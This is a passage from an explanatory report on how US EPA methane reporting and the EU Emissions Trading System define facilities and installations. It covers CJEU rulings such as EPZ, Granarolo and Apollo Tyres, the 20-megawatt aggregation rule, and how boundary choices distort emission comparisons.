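Readers can correct for some of this by dividing a facility's emissions by its gas production. Each production facility must also report how much gas its wells produced, according to EPA's *Onshore Production Facility Level Requirements*. If A sold typical wells, its emissions and gas production both fell by half, so its emissions per unit of gas did not change. The correction works less well if A sold its oldest and leakiest wells, since its emissions per unit of gas would then fall without any repairs. It also doesn't recover the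 emissions of companies that have stopped filing.

### What a basin total hides

With the broad definition, nobody can check a basin total against a measurement at one site. If all the emissions from the operator with 40 pads were methane, its 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent would be about 1,430 tonnes of methane a year at the program's current conversion factor of 28. That would average 163 kilograms an hour for the basin and about 4 kilograms an hour for each pad.

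Now suppose that an aircraft crew measures 60 kilograms an hour at one pad. The operator's filing could still be correct, because the other 39 pads may emit less than 4 kilograms an hour each, or the leak may have lasted only an afternoon. It could also be far too low. If the operator had reported a figure for that pad, investigators still couldn't be sure whether the filing was correct, because a brief measurement can differ from an annual average, but they would know where to look next.

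### Measuring small sites and whole basins

Two recent studies measured methane at different scales. In *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions*, Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025) built their estimate from measurements of individual sites. They compiled 1,901 ground measurements from 16 earlier studies, using methods that could detect as little as about 0.1 kilograms an hour. They sorted the sites into six groups of well sites, by gas production, and three groups of compressor stations and processing plants. For each active site in the contiguous US, a model determined whether it was emitting, then drew an emission rate based on measurements from its group. They ran the model 500 times to estimate the uncertainty and added flare emissions separately, using satellite data.

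The estimate for 2021 was 14.6 million tonnes of methane (12.7 to 16.8 million). Sites emitting less than 100 kilograms an hour accounted for 70 percent of the total (61 to 81 percent), including 30 percent from sites emitting less than 10 kilograms an hour. Well sites that produced a tenth of the country's oil and gas accounted for 67 to 90 percent of all well-site emissions.

A site that emits 100 kilograms of methane an hour all year releases 876 tonnes, or about 24,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is close to the reporting threshold. If every site were its own facility and only methane counted, sites that emit roughly 70 percent of the industry's methane would be exempt. Carbon dioxide from engines and flares would push some of them over the threshold, but the result still supports EPA's decision to combine sites.

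The estimate uses a small sample to represent a very large number of sites, and the researchers removed measurements they knew came from certain short, intense events. This could understate the share of large emitters, which is emphasized in several aerial surveys. However, Williams and colleagues found that the estimate broadly agreed with aerial data from several major basins.

In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) measured methane across whole regions with MethaneAIR, an instrument on a jet flying at about 12 kilometers. They surveyed parts of 12 basins that supplied 70 percent of onshore production in 2023. After subtracting estimates for farms, landfills, coal mines and other sources, they attributed about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year to oil and gas, about five times EPA's figure for the same areas.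 The ratio varied from 1.3 in the Barnett basin to 7.9 in Greater Green River.

All the flights were in daytime and lasted about two hours each, and three basins had only one flight. EPA's figures were for 2020, three years before the flights. These limits make the ratios for individual basins less certain than the overall finding that EPA's figure was too low.

### Threshold or calculation method

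This fivefold gap is between MacKay and colleagues' measurements and EPA's national inventory, which has no reporting threshold, so the gap doesn't measure what companies leave out of their reports. For some sources, the inventory takes average emission rates from company reports and applies them to all the wells in the country (EPA 2022). The inventory therefore includes operators below 25,000 tonnes, even though they file no reports. The threshold can affect the inventory only indirectly, if small operators' wells leak at a different rate from those of the larger companies that supply the averages.

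Part of the gap may come from where the inventory places emissions. It assigns about 1.6 million tonnes of methane to the surveyed areas and 6.1 million to the rest of the onshore industry in the contiguous US, even though the rest supplies only 30 percent of production. The total of 7.7 million tonnes is about half of the national estimate by Williams and colleagues. Allowing for the different years, the inventory may therefore be low by a factor of about two nationally and five in the surveyed areas. MacKay and colleagues suggest that average emission rates per well may not represent individual basins.

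A comparison with company filings would need a different calculation. Let M be the measured emissions of a basin, R the total that companies reported, and c the share of actual emissions that comes from operators and equipment the rule covers. If the measurement is right, the gap has two parts:

M − R = (1 − c)M + (cM − R)

The first part is a definitional error caused by scope and threshold. The second comes from incorrect figures in the filings, usually because of the calculation method. Suppose M is 200,000 tonnes and R is 100,000. If c is 85 percent, EPA's 2010 estimate, definitions account for 30,000 tonnes of the gap and incorrect figures for 70,000. If c is 60 percent, the split is 80,000 and 20,000.

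EPA made its estimate of 85 percent before any producer had reported under the rule. The true share could be considerably lower if small operators hold many of the low-producing wells that Williams and colleagues found to cause most well-site emissions. Without a good estimate of c, EPA cannot tell from a measured gap whether it should change the threshold or the formulas.

The 2010 rule did not cover gathering pipelines or boosting stations. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* revisions of 2015 added them, along with emissions from completing hydraulically fractured oil wells, so totals from before and after that change are not comparable.

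Changing the facility boundary would not correct errors in how producers calculated emissions. For many kinds of equipment, the 2010 rule had them count devices and multiply by a standard emission factor. A producer could follow this method exactly and still miss a broken valve that leaked a hundred times the average.

### The dispute over site-level reporting

Many in the industry at first challenged the basin definition as "fundamentally unworkable" because it combined so much equipment, according to the law firm Spilman. The later dispute was over how much detail to report within each basin. Environmental groups wanted figures for individual sites, so that outsiders could compare them with measurements. One of these groups, the Environmental Defense Fund, employs most of the researchers behind both methane studies. Producers objected to the work of compiling and filing separate figures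 for so many small sites.

Site-level figures would make it possible to trace a discrepancy to a particular place, but many would still be calculated by multiplying an equipment count by a standard emission factor. Comparing such a figure with a measurement would mostly test the factor. That is useful to EPA, but it tells the public less about an operator's performance than they might expect from the label "site-level data".

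The 2015 revisions had already required producers to identify their wells. The 2024 rule required more detail but kept the same facility boundary. All the wells that one company owns or operates in a basin are still one facility, as the trade group Energy Workforce's *Subpart W Information Impacts for Sector* (2024) notes, and the threshold still applies to their combined emissions. But producers above the threshold must now report emissions for each well pad, and gathering companies must report them for each site. Both must also report certain large releases that the standard emission factors would miss.

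Under this arrangement, an operator's total emissions across the basin determine whether it must report, but the report gives figures for each site. An operator with 40 pads emitting 1,000 tonnes each would still have to report, and others could compare its 40 figures with measurements. Two unrelated operators with 20 such pads each would still report nothing. Site figures are first required in the reports for 2025. EPA has postponed the deadline for those reports from March 2026 to March 2027, and companies may not have to file them if its pending proposal becomes final before then.

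## Installation in the EU Emissions Trading System

The boundary of an installation in the EU ETS depends mainly on how equipment works together, whereas the boundary of a facility in the US rules depends mainly on land and ownership. Article 3(e) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the law that created the system, contains no reference to owners or adjoining land. A power plant and a coal store 800 meters away can therefore be one installation, while a boiler house and a power unit on the same factory site can be two.

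### The parts of Article 3(e)

Every installation has at its core a stationary technical unit that carries out at least one activity listed in Annex I of the directive. The list includes burning fuel where the total rated thermal input, the rate at which the equipment can take in energy from fuel, exceeds 20 megawatts. Vehicles don't qualify because they aren't stationary. The annex exempts installations, or parts of them, used for research, development and testing.

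Most factories also carry out activities that the annex doesn't list, such as storing fuel or cooling water. An unlisted activity becomes part of the installation if it meets three conditions: it is directly associated with the listed activity, has a technical connection with it, and could affect emissions and pollution. Each condition concerns the relationship to the listed activity, so a repair shop that serves only a power plant's coal store would presumably still need its own link to the plant's combustion.

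These conditions are matters of judgment, so two authorities can agree on the physical facts about a plant and still disagree about its boundary. National courts have several times referred such disagreements to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for them.

### Site, installation, unit and operator

Under the European Commission's December 2023 guidance on the directive's scope, a site can hold several installations, and an installation can hold several units, such as boilers and kilns. The Commission advises authorities to draw installation boundaries broadly. This advice favors coverage, because merging groups of units can never lower a registry's total.

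Each installation has one operator, which must hold a permit for it. The directive describes the operator as whoever runs or controls the installation, and countries may extend the term to anyone who has been delegated decisive economic power over its technical functioning. Under the guidance, control prevails over ownership, so a contractor that controls a factory's boilers is the operator even if the factory owns them. The Commission declines to define "operator" or "site" itself, so countries can interpret the terms differently.

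Article 3(e) defines an installation by its technology, but the one-operator rule means that its boundary can also depend on which companies run the equipment. Suppose a refinery and a hydrogen plant are so closely integrated that they form one installation, but unrelated companies run them. Either one company must answer for emissions that it doesn't control, or the authority must split a single process into two installations.

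Under Article 6 of the directive, an authority may issue a permit for only part of an installation, or one permit for several installations that share a site and an operator. The number of permits may therefore differ from the number of installations.

### A coal store across the road

The CJEU ruled on distance in *Elektriciteits Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland EPZ NV v Bestuur van de Nederlandse Emissieautoriteit* (2016). EPZ ran a 406-megawatt power plant in the Netherlands that burned about 2,500 tonnes of coal a day. It stored the coal for six months to a year about 800 meters away, across a public road, and moved it to the plant by conveyor belt. Stored coal slowly heats itself and releases carbon dioxide. The Dutch emissions authority wanted EPZ to count these emissions, while EPZ argued that it should be able to deduct the lost coal.

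The Dutch court asked the CJEU whether the coal store was part of the power plant's installation. Nothing in the case file showed that the store's self-heating exceeded 20 megawatts, so the store could not be an installation by itself. It could belong to the plant's installation only as an associated activity, and the CJEU found that it did. The plant could not run without coal, which was enough for a direct association. The conveyor belt and the way EPZ organized the store provided the technical connection, and the self-heating affected emissions. The road and the 800 meters between the store and the plant made no difference.

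The other question was about arithmetic. EPZ calculated its fuel use from deliveries and stocks:

Fuel used = fuel purchased − fuel exported + opening stock − closing stock

The CJEU ruled that self-heated coal did not count as "exported", because it had burned and had not left for another user. If it had counted, the report would have omitted its emissions. At 2,500 tonnes a day, the plant burned about 912,500 tonnes of coal a year. If half a percent of that was lost in storage, the store released about 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 2.4 tonnes for each tonne of coal.

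Under this ruling, an authority cannot exclude a nearby coal store from an installation because of its distance from the power plant or because a public road separates them. The ruling also complicates the Commission's hierarchy of site, installation and unit. The plant and the store are two sites in ordinary language but form one installation, so an installation can be larger than a site unless an authority interprets "site" broadly enough to cover both.

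The scope of the ruling is less clear. Every coal plant needs a mine or a port as much as it needs a store, so the "essential" test alone would make installations far too large. The technical connection has to limit them. The CJEU said this connection exists when an activity is integrated into the same technical process as the plant's combustion. A store linked to the plant by conveyor belt easily meets that test, but one that sends its coal by truck might not, even if it holds the same coal and is closer to the plant.

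### What happens when a dairy sells its power unit

Granarolo, an Italian dairy company, had a factory with a boiler house rated above 20 megawatts, which brought the factory into the ETS. In 2013 it built a combined heat and power unit on the factory site, which produces electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. The unit was rated below 20 megawatts, and the Italian authority added it to Granarolo's permit. In 2017 Granarolo sold the unit to the energy company E.ON and signed a 12-year contract to buy energy from E.ON. Granarolo then asked the authority to take the unit's emissions off its permit.

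The authority refused, arguing that the factory and the unit still worked together, that the contract left Granarolo in control, and that separating them would let companies escape the system by dividing up their plants. The dispute reached the CJEU as *Granarolo SpA contro Ministero dell'Ambiente e della Tutela del Territorio* (2021).

The CJEU held that contracts are irrelevant to the boundary of an installation because Article 3(e) concerns physical facts. It then applied the "essential" test from the EPZ case more strictly than the Italian authority had. The listed activity was combustion in the boiler house, and making yogurt or cheese is not on the list. To be directly associated with that activity, the power unit therefore had to serve the boiler house, and supplying the dairy was not enough. The case file also indicated that the factory, including its boiler house, could keep running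 if the power unit stopped. The boiler house and the power unit were therefore not one installation, subject to the Italian court's check of the facts.

Most industrial activities have an energy supply, so the CJEU treated one as a technical connection only if it is integrated into the listed activity's own process in a specific and distinctive way. The Commission's 2023 guidance leaves room for power and data cables to count as a technical connection, but they would have to pass this test. A cable that only delivers electricity to a kiln would probably fail. Cables through which one control system continuously adjusts a kiln and its fuel mill would be more likely to pass, at least if the kiln couldn't work properly without them.

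Contracts matter in identifying the operator. E.ON needed Granarolo's consent for works on the unit and had to compensate it if deliveries fell short. Granarolo would get a discount after ten and a half years and could buy the unit back. The CJEU found that these rights did not give Granarolo control over how the unit ran. E.ON could raise production and sell the extra electricity to the public grid, or cut production and pay the compensation. Granarolo was no longer the operator, so it was entitled to have its permit changed.

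Suppose the boiler house emits 30,000 tonnes a year and the power unit 20,000. The registry would record 50,000 tonnes before the change and 30,000 after it, because the power unit is too small to need a permit on its own. As with the separately owned gas plants at US landfills, the registry would no longer include emissions from equipment that is still running.

The sale changed no pipes or boilers, so if there were two installations after it under the ruling's physical test, there should have been two before it, even though Granarolo's permit covered both from 2013. The owner of an identical factory who never sold its power unit might then argue that the two are separate installations. The CJEU did not have to decide that case, because Granarolo had also ceased to be the power unit's operator. Until someone brings such a case, two dairies with the same equipment can report different emissions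 totals.

The ruling also leaves the opposite case unresolved, because the CJEU allowed Granarolo's request on the condition that the boiler house and the power unit were not one installation. If a power unit were integrated with the boiler house and its owner sold the unit, two companies would control parts of one installation.

The Italian authority had some reason to worry about companies dividing up their plants. The original annex added together the capacities of one operator's activities "in the same installation or on the same site", but the version that applied to Granarolo mentions only the same installation. Even the older wording would not have covered the sale, because it applied only to the activities of a single operator. The remaining safeguard is the general EU ban on abuse of law, which covers wholly artificial arrangements with no economic reality. The CJEU saw no sign of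 such an arrangement here, since E.ON ran a real business. The ban could apply to a sham sale to a shell company, but an authority would have to prove that the sale was a sham.

### Equipment that emits nothing

Some equipment releases no greenhouse gas but makes other equipment burn more fuel. Energieversorgungscenter Dresden-Wilschdorf (EDW) ran a gas-fired heat and power plant in Germany that supplied only a semiconductor factory. Part of the plant's heat drove cooling machines, which provided the factory with chilled water. The machines emitted only noise, but because of that noise, the German pollution permit treated them and the power plant as one plant. Under German law, that permit determined the ETS boundary.

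A Berlin court asked whether EU law allowed this. The CJEU answered that noise could not bring the machines into an ETS installation, because "emissions and pollution" in the ETS directive means greenhouse gases only (reproduced in Danish in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.267*, 2021). But the machines did not have to emit any gas themselves. Their demand for heat affected how hard the power plant ran, so they could affect its emissions. That possibility was enough to make them part of the installation if they also met the other conditions.

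After the EDW ruling, national authorities can no longer copy an installation's boundary from a different permit, but the ruling gave them a broad reading of the last condition in Article 3(e). The CJEU left the rest of the test to the Berlin court. Under the reasoning in Granarolo, it isn't clear that the cooling machines would pass. They use heat from the power plant but don't help it burn gas, and the plant could presumably run without them. Unlike a coal store, which comes before combustion and makes it possible, they come after it. The CJEU cited the Granarolo test in EDW but didn't explain how it applies to such equipment.

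Including the cooling machines in the installation can change efficiency comparisons, even though emissions stay the same. Suppose a plant emits 50,000 tonnes and produces 200 gigawatt-hours of heat a year. It sends 80 gigawatt-hours of that heat to cooling machines, which turn it into 56 gigawatt-hours of cold.

| Boundary | Energy leaving the installation | Tonnes per gigawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
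| Machines outside | 200 GWh of heat | 250 |
| Machines inside | 120 GWh of heat and 56 GWh of cold | 284 |

The plant appears 14 percent more polluting when the machines are counted as part of the installation. The boundary also directly affected EDW's finances, because the number of free allowances it could receive depended partly on whether the machines were included.

The CJEU had taken a different approach in *Trinseo Deutschland Anlagengesellschaft mbH v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, where a company sought to bring its plant into the system in its own right. The plant made polycarbonate, a plastic, using steam from a plant that another company operated on the same site. At the time, the directive applied to "emissions from the activities listed in Annex I". The CJEU concluded in 2018 that a listed activity was covered only if it generated greenhouse gas emissions itself. Equipment that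 emitted nothing could therefore be part of someone else's installation but could not qualify as an installation on its own.

In 2023 the EU changed this basis by removing the words "emissions from", so the directive now applies to the listed activities themselves. A plant must still carry out a listed activity and reach any threshold for it, but it no longer needs to have direct emissions. The amendment can therefore add installations to the registry without adding any emissions, and average emissions per installation could fall even if no plant cut its own.

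### Which fires count as combustion

Countries disagreed over furnaces inside factories before the EU defined combustion. The later definition, in Article 3(t), covers any oxidation of fuels, regardless of how the plant uses the energy. Burning fuel in a factory furnace to heat metal directly therefore counts as combustion, as does burning it in a boiler that drives a turbine.

The CJEU read this definition broadly in *ExxonMobil Production Deutschland GmbH v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019). Until the end of 2013, ExxonMobil ran a plant in Steyerberg, Germany, that removed sulfur from natural gas. In one step, the plant oxidized hydrogen sulfide to recover the sulfur, which produced heat but no new carbon dioxide. The plant did release carbon dioxide that was already in the gas underground. ExxonMobil and the Commission argued that such a plant was outside the ETS.

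The CJEU disagreed. It held that the oxidation was combustion even though it created no greenhouse gas, and that the plant released carbon dioxide into the air, wherever that gas came from. National authorities could therefore no longer exclude a process because its heat was a by-product or because its carbon dioxide was already in the raw material.

The Berlin court had also asked whether the plant was an "electricity generator", a label that restricts free allowances. The directive applies it to an installation that has sold electricity to third parties since 2005 and carries out no listed activity except combustion. The CJEU applied the label even though the plant's small power station mainly served its own needs and, in some years, the plant consumed more electricity than it produced. The power station continuously fed a little electricity into the public grid. Analysts cited in BloombergQuint's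 *Exxon's Loss In a Court Case in Europe May Be a Gain* say the ruling could affect about 3,000 factories.

Broad boundaries can thus affect how an installation is classified, an effect that isn't visible in its total emissions. Because the power station was inside the installation, its small sales helped determine the legal classification of the whole gas plant. If the station had been a separate installation, those sales would have counted only toward its own classification. Someone who groups ETS entries by this classification could count a gas processing plant as part of the power industry.

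The annex's categories have a similar weakness. EPZ's coal plant and Granarolo's dairy both entered the system under the category "combustion of fuels". That category's total combines emissions from power companies and from many manufacturers with large boilers, so it is a poor measure of the power sector's emissions.

### One chemical site, several answers

The rulings have not made national permits uniform. In its 2023 guidance, the Commission acknowledges that some member states permit a chemical site as one installation while others permit a similar site as several. For example, one country might treat a chemical site that emits 120,000 tonnes a year as a single installation, while another might divide a site with the same emissions into four installations emitting 60,000, 30,000, 15,000 and 15,000 tonnes.

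The countries report the same emissions, but the second appears to have four small or medium plants instead of one large one. Half of the second country's installations emit less than 25,000 tonnes, and the smallest might qualify for the exclusion that EU countries may grant to small installations. In 2024, more than half of all ETS installations emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, but some of these may be parts of large sites rather than small plants, and the count alone doesn't show how many.

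The guidance also says that some countries treat a combined heat and power plant as part of the factory it supplies, while others treat it as a separate installation. This choice can matter more than how chemical sites are divided, because the power plant often burns most of the fuel. Suppose a paper mill makes 200,000 tonnes of paper a year, and its own equipment emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide while its heat and power plant emits 70,000.

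| National practice | Entry for the mill | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant inside | 80,000 | 0.40 |
| Power plant separate | 10,000 | 0.05 |

An analyst who compared the two entries would find an eightfold difference between identical mills. Granarolo gives countries a reason to separate a power plant from a factory when the plant supplies only the factory's production. The result may differ for a paper mill, because paper production is a listed activity and dairy production is not. There is a stronger case for treating a power plant as part of the mill if it is essential to making paper. That depends largely on whether the mill could keep running on electricity and heat from elsewhere.

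The Commission's advice to draw boundaries broadly would reduce these differences if every authority followed it the same way. But the CJEU's rulings limit how broad a boundary can be, and existing permits reflect years of national practice. A country that changed its practice now would also create a break in its data.

### The same plant in the industrial emissions data

Large plants in the EU usually also need a pollution permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive. Its definition of an installation and the ETS definition both come from the same 1996 law and share most of their wording. In the EDW case, the German government argued that this similarity allowed it to use one boundary for both purposes. The CJEU rejected the argument because the laws have different aims and different definitions of emissions and pollution.

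| | EU ETS | Industrial Emissions Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for burning fuel | More than 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more |
| Associated activities | Technical connection with activities on the site | Technical connection, and on the same site |
| Emissions and pollution | Greenhouse gases | Substances, vibrations, heat or noise released to air, water or land |

Each row can produce a different boundary. A boiler house rated at 30 megawatts is in the ETS, but it may not appear in the industrial emissions data unless it serves another activity listed in the Industrial Emissions Directive. EPZ's coal store is part of the ETS installation however far it is from the plant, but under the Industrial Emissions Directive an authority would also have to decide that the two were on the same site. EDW's cooling machines came under the German pollution permit because of their noise, but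 noise was not enough to bring them into the ETS.

The EU publishes data on industrial pollution through its Industrial Emissions Portal, whose rules define sites, facilities and installations separately. The European Commission has written guidance on applying these definitions consistently. This can make the portal's entries easier to compare with each other, but it doesn't make them match ETS entries, because the portal and the ETS define "installation" differently.

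Researchers might link the datasets to find out, for example, whether plants that cut carbon dioxide also cut nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. Suppose a chemical site has three ETS installations that emit 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the industrial emissions data show the whole site as one installation with 300 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. The ratio of nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide then depends on how the researcher links the entries.

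| Method | Nitrogen oxides (tonnes) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | Kilograms per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the site to its largest ETS installation | 300 | 60,000 | 5.0 |
| Copy the site's figure to all three | 900 | 120,000 | 7.5 |
| Add up the three before matching | 300 | 120,000 | 2.5 |

Only the last method is correct. In general, a researcher has to combine entries on both sides until each group covers exactly the same equipment. Matching by company name won't do this reliably, since one site can have several operators. Matching by address would join E.ON's power unit to Granarolo's dairy, although the CJEU treated them as separate.

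Even totals for the whole site can give the wrong ratio. If the smallest of the three ETS installations were a boiler house below the other directive's threshold, the 300 tonnes of nitrogen oxides would come from the other two. The correct ratio for those two would be 3.0 kilograms per tonne, but the site totals would still give 2.5. The researcher would need a list of the equipment each permit covers to notice the mismatch.

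## Adding units together: the EU's 20 megawatt threshold

Once an authority has decided which equipment belongs to an installation and who operates it, the authority must then work out whether the installation is large enough for the ETS. For plants that burn fuel, the threshold is a total rated thermal input of more than 20 megawatts. This measures capacity, which is a poor guide to what a plant emits. A 21-megawatt gas plant that runs for 500 hours a year is in the system and emits about 2,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a 19-megawatt gas plant that runs all year is outside it and emits about 33,600 tonnes.

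Capacity has the advantage of rarely changing. The US program's main threshold depends on each year's emissions, so it needs its five-year exit rule partly to stop plants from repeatedly entering and leaving the program.

### From a list of units to a decision

The aggregation rule is in Annex I of the ETS directive, and the Commission's 2023 guidance explains how to apply it. Under the rules in force from 2026, an authority takes these steps:

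1. List every unit in the installation that burns fuel, such as boilers, turbines, engines, furnaces, dryers and flares.
2. Set aside the units rated under 3 megawatts.
3. Add up the rated inputs of the remaining units.
4. Compare the sum with 20 megawatts. The installation is in if the sum is higher.
5. If the installation is in, put the small units back. Its permit then covers all the units that burn fuel, whatever their size, apart from waste incinerators.

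If q is the rated input of a unit, the calculation is:

Counted capacity C = the sum of q over all units with q ≥ 3

Covered capacity = the sum of q over all units if C > 20, and zero otherwise

Leaving out the small units is a de minimis rule, meaning one that ignores amounts too small to matter. It lets the authority decide without looking up the rating of every space heater. But together, small units can make up a large share of an installation's capacity. In the Commission's example, an installation has three units of 4 megawatts, one of 9 and eight of 2. The eight small units make up 43 percent of its capacity but don't count toward the 20 megawatt threshold. The other four add up to 21 megawatts, so the ETS covers the installation's full 37 megawatts.

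Small changes to this example remove the whole plant.

| Arrangement | Megawatts counted | Megawatts covered |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's example | 21 | 37 |
| The 9-megawatt boiler has a separate operator | 12 and 9 | 0 |
| Two 2-megawatt units replace one of the 4-megawatt units | 17 | 0 |
| An 8-megawatt boiler replaces the 9-megawatt one | 20 | 0 |

In the second row, the boiler has a separate operator, so it counts as its own installation, and neither installation reaches the threshold. The plant in the last row falls outside the registry because its units add up to exactly 20 MW, and the total has to be more than 20. If the original plant burned gas and ran for the equivalent of 4,000 hours a year at full load, it would emit about 30,000 tonnes. The registry would include all of those emissions in the first row and none in the second or third, although the plant's capacity is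 the same in all three.

Some industries have production thresholds instead: 500 tonnes a day for rotary cement kilns, 20 tonnes a day for glass and 2.5 tonnes an hour for steel (Bogachev and Venmans 2026, *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*). For a unit that serves one of these activities, the production threshold takes precedence over the 20 megawatt threshold. A glassworks can therefore be in the ETS with a furnace well below 20 megawatts, and its small heaters are covered too.

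### What changed for biomass in 2026

Before 2026, step 2 also removed any unit that burned only biomass, even if it used fossil fuel to start up or shut down. Installations that used only biomass were outside the system. Biomass units now count toward the 20 megawatts, but an installation is excluded if biomass that meets the EU's sustainability criteria produced, on average, more than 95 percent of its emissions over an earlier five-year period.

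The old rule had an odd result. Emissions from qualifying biomass count as zero in the ETS, so a plant that burned mostly wood and a little gas could report almost no emissions and still receive free allowances for its heat. The 95 percent limit removes the plants for which this mattered most. Together, the two changes can move plants in either direction:

| Plant | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
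| Sawmill with a 15-megawatt biomass boiler and an 8-megawatt gas boiler; biomass produces 93% of emissions | Out (8 megawatts counted) | In (23 megawatts counted) |
| Heating plant with a 60-megawatt biomass boiler and a 21-megawatt gas boiler; biomass produces 97% of emissions | In (21 megawatts counted) | Out (over 95% biomass) |

If the sawmill's gas boiler emits 3,000 tonnes a year and the heating plant's emits 4,000, the registry gains the 3,000 and loses the 4,000. Its total would fall by 1,000 tonnes from 2025 to 2026 even if both plants burned exactly what they had burned the year before.

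### Why the kiln is the unit and not the burner

Because of the de minimis rule, the sum depends on the boundary of each unit as well as the boundary of the installation. A 12-megawatt kiln might have six burners of 2 megawatts each. If the kiln is the unit, it adds 12 megawatts to the sum. If each burner is a unit, all six are under the 3-megawatt minimum and the kiln adds nothing.

Annex I doesn't settle this, because its list of possible units includes both burners and kilns. The Commission's guidance treats the kiln as the unit. This is sensible because the burners all heat the same chamber, and their number is a design choice that has little to do with how much fuel the kiln needs. If each burner counted as a unit, a manufacturer could take a large kiln out of the calculation by fitting more, smaller burners.

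The guidance can't prevent the same thing when the equipment really is separate. Seven 3-megawatt boilers add up to 21 megawatts, which puts an installation in the ETS. Twelve 2.9-megawatt boilers have a combined capacity of 34.8 megawatts but count as zero, because each is under 3 megawatts. Operators can have good reasons to buy several small boilers, such as keeping some heat available during repairs, and an authority that sees only the list of units can't tell whether the 3-megawatt rule was one of the reasons.

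### Backup boilers and software limits

Factories often keep a spare boiler in case the main one fails. Under the guidance, the spare counts toward the 20-megawatt threshold unless something verifiably prevents the two from running at the same time, and a company's habit of running only one is not enough. A plant with a 12-megawatt boiler and an identical spare counts as 24 megawatts if both can run at once, and as 12 if a lock on the fuel supply makes that impossible.

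Derating a unit, or lowering its maximum input, raises a similar problem. The CJEU dealt with both in a case about a Hungarian tire factory owned by Apollo Tyres, which the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.270* (2021) reproduces in Danish with a commentary. The factory had three steam boilers, each capable of more than 12 megawatts. Software limited them to 8.991, 8.791 and 8.962 megawatts, and another mechanism allowed only two to run at once. The company kept one boiler off so that the total would stay below 20 megawatts. In March 2020 the Hungarian ministry fined it 29 million forints (about €81,200) for emitting greenhouse gases without a permit, on the grounds that the factory needed one despite these limits.

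Apollo needed both limits to get below the threshold:

| Limits that the authority accepts | Combined input (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Neither | More than 36 |
| Software only | 26.744 |
| Two boilers at a time only | More than 24 |
| Both | 17.953 |

The CJEU ruled that the maximum rated input normally counts, even if a plant never uses it. One reason was that authorities would find it very hard to make anyone hold a permit or surrender allowances if operators could enter and leave the system through simple, temporary changes to how much fuel they burned. The CJEU also inferred that an idle unit doesn't drop out of the calculation automatically, because the directive lets countries exempt backup units that have run for no more than 300 hours a year in each of three years.

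But the ruling allows an exception if the limit is permanent and the authority can check that it is. A limit is permanent if the operator can't undo it without major technical work or the authority's permission. The operator has to provide the evidence. The same conditions apply to a boiler that the operator has shut down.

The CJEU left it to the court in Budapest to apply this test, and it isn't obvious that Apollo would pass. The company had gas records and daily boiler logs, but these show how the boilers had run and don't prove that the third couldn't be started later. A software limit that a technician could easily remove would presumably fail unless the law required permission to remove it. Apollo's air permit may have been its best evidence, since it described two boilers running together at 17.953 megawatts, but it would help only if it barred the company from exceeding that capacity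 without approval from the relevant authority.

According to the University of Copenhagen commentary, the test will probably also apply to other thresholds based on technical capacity. The commentary also notes that if no limit could count, Apollo would have faced the ETS penalty of at least €100 for each tonne not covered by an allowance, and would have missed out on the free allowances that other factories received.

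Under Hungary's rules, a backup unit that is exempt from surrendering allowances still counts toward the 20 megawatt threshold. Its capacity can therefore bring the rest of a plant into the system, even though the unit itself remains exempt.

A plant can also fall below the threshold because it has become cleaner. Suppose a factory with 25 megawatts of gas boilers replaces 10 megawatts of them with electric heat pumps. Article 2 of the directive, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 2024, lets operators stay in the ETS until the end of the current or next five-year period if they change an installation's production processes to cut emissions and it no longer meets the threshold. Without this option, a company could lose its free allowances by electrifying. But it also means the registry can include a 15-megawatt plant whose operator chose to stay and omit an identical one that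 was never larger.

### Exclusions that each country can choose

An installation above 20 megawatts may still be missing from the ETS, because countries can exclude small emitters. They have two main options, both of which ignore emissions from biomass:

| | Conditions in each of the three preceding years | What must replace the ETS |
|---|---|---|
| Small installations | Less than 25,000 tonnes, and less than 35 megawatts if the installation burns fuel | Measures that achieve an equivalent contribution to emission cuts, such as a carbon tax |
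| Very small emitters | Less than 2,500 tonnes | Simplified monitoring only |

Countries can also exclude hospitals that take equivalent measures. An excluded installation returns to the ETS if it reaches the relevant limit in any single year.

Countries may use both options, one or neither, so their lists of installations can differ even if their industries are the same. Suppose each of three countries has four gas-fired plants: one of 21 megawatts that emits 2,100 tonnes, one of 30 megawatts that emits 15,000, one of 40 megawatts that emits 15,000, and one of 30 megawatts that emits 26,000.

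| National choice | Installations | Tonnes reported |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 4 | 58,100 |
| Very small emitters only | 3 | 56,000 |
| Both options | 2 | 41,000 |

The 40-megawatt plant is covered under every choice, but the last choice excludes the 30-megawatt plant, which has the same emissions. The difference between the countries is large in this example because all the plants are small. Excluded plants account for very little of the EU's emissions, but a comparison of how many plants two countries regulate could still be badly wrong.

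The 20-megawatt threshold will probably stay. The 2023 revision of the directive required the European Commission to consider lowering it, but the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would revise much of the system, leaves it unchanged. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment found that from 2028 a second carbon market, ETS2, would cover most emissions from smaller plants, so the benefit of a lower threshold would not justify the paperwork.

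That argument is reasonable for carbon prices, but it doesn't solve the problem for a registry of plants, because ETS2 regulates the companies that supply fuel. A supplier's total will include the emissions from a 15-megawatt boiler without identifying the boiler.

The proposal would also bring in non-hazardous waste incinerators from 2031 if they can burn more than 3 tonnes an hour. At a typical heat content of 10 gigajoules per tonne, that is about 8 megawatts. The ETS would then cover some waste incinerators less than half the size of gas boilers that remain outside it.

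### Do companies keep plants below the threshold?

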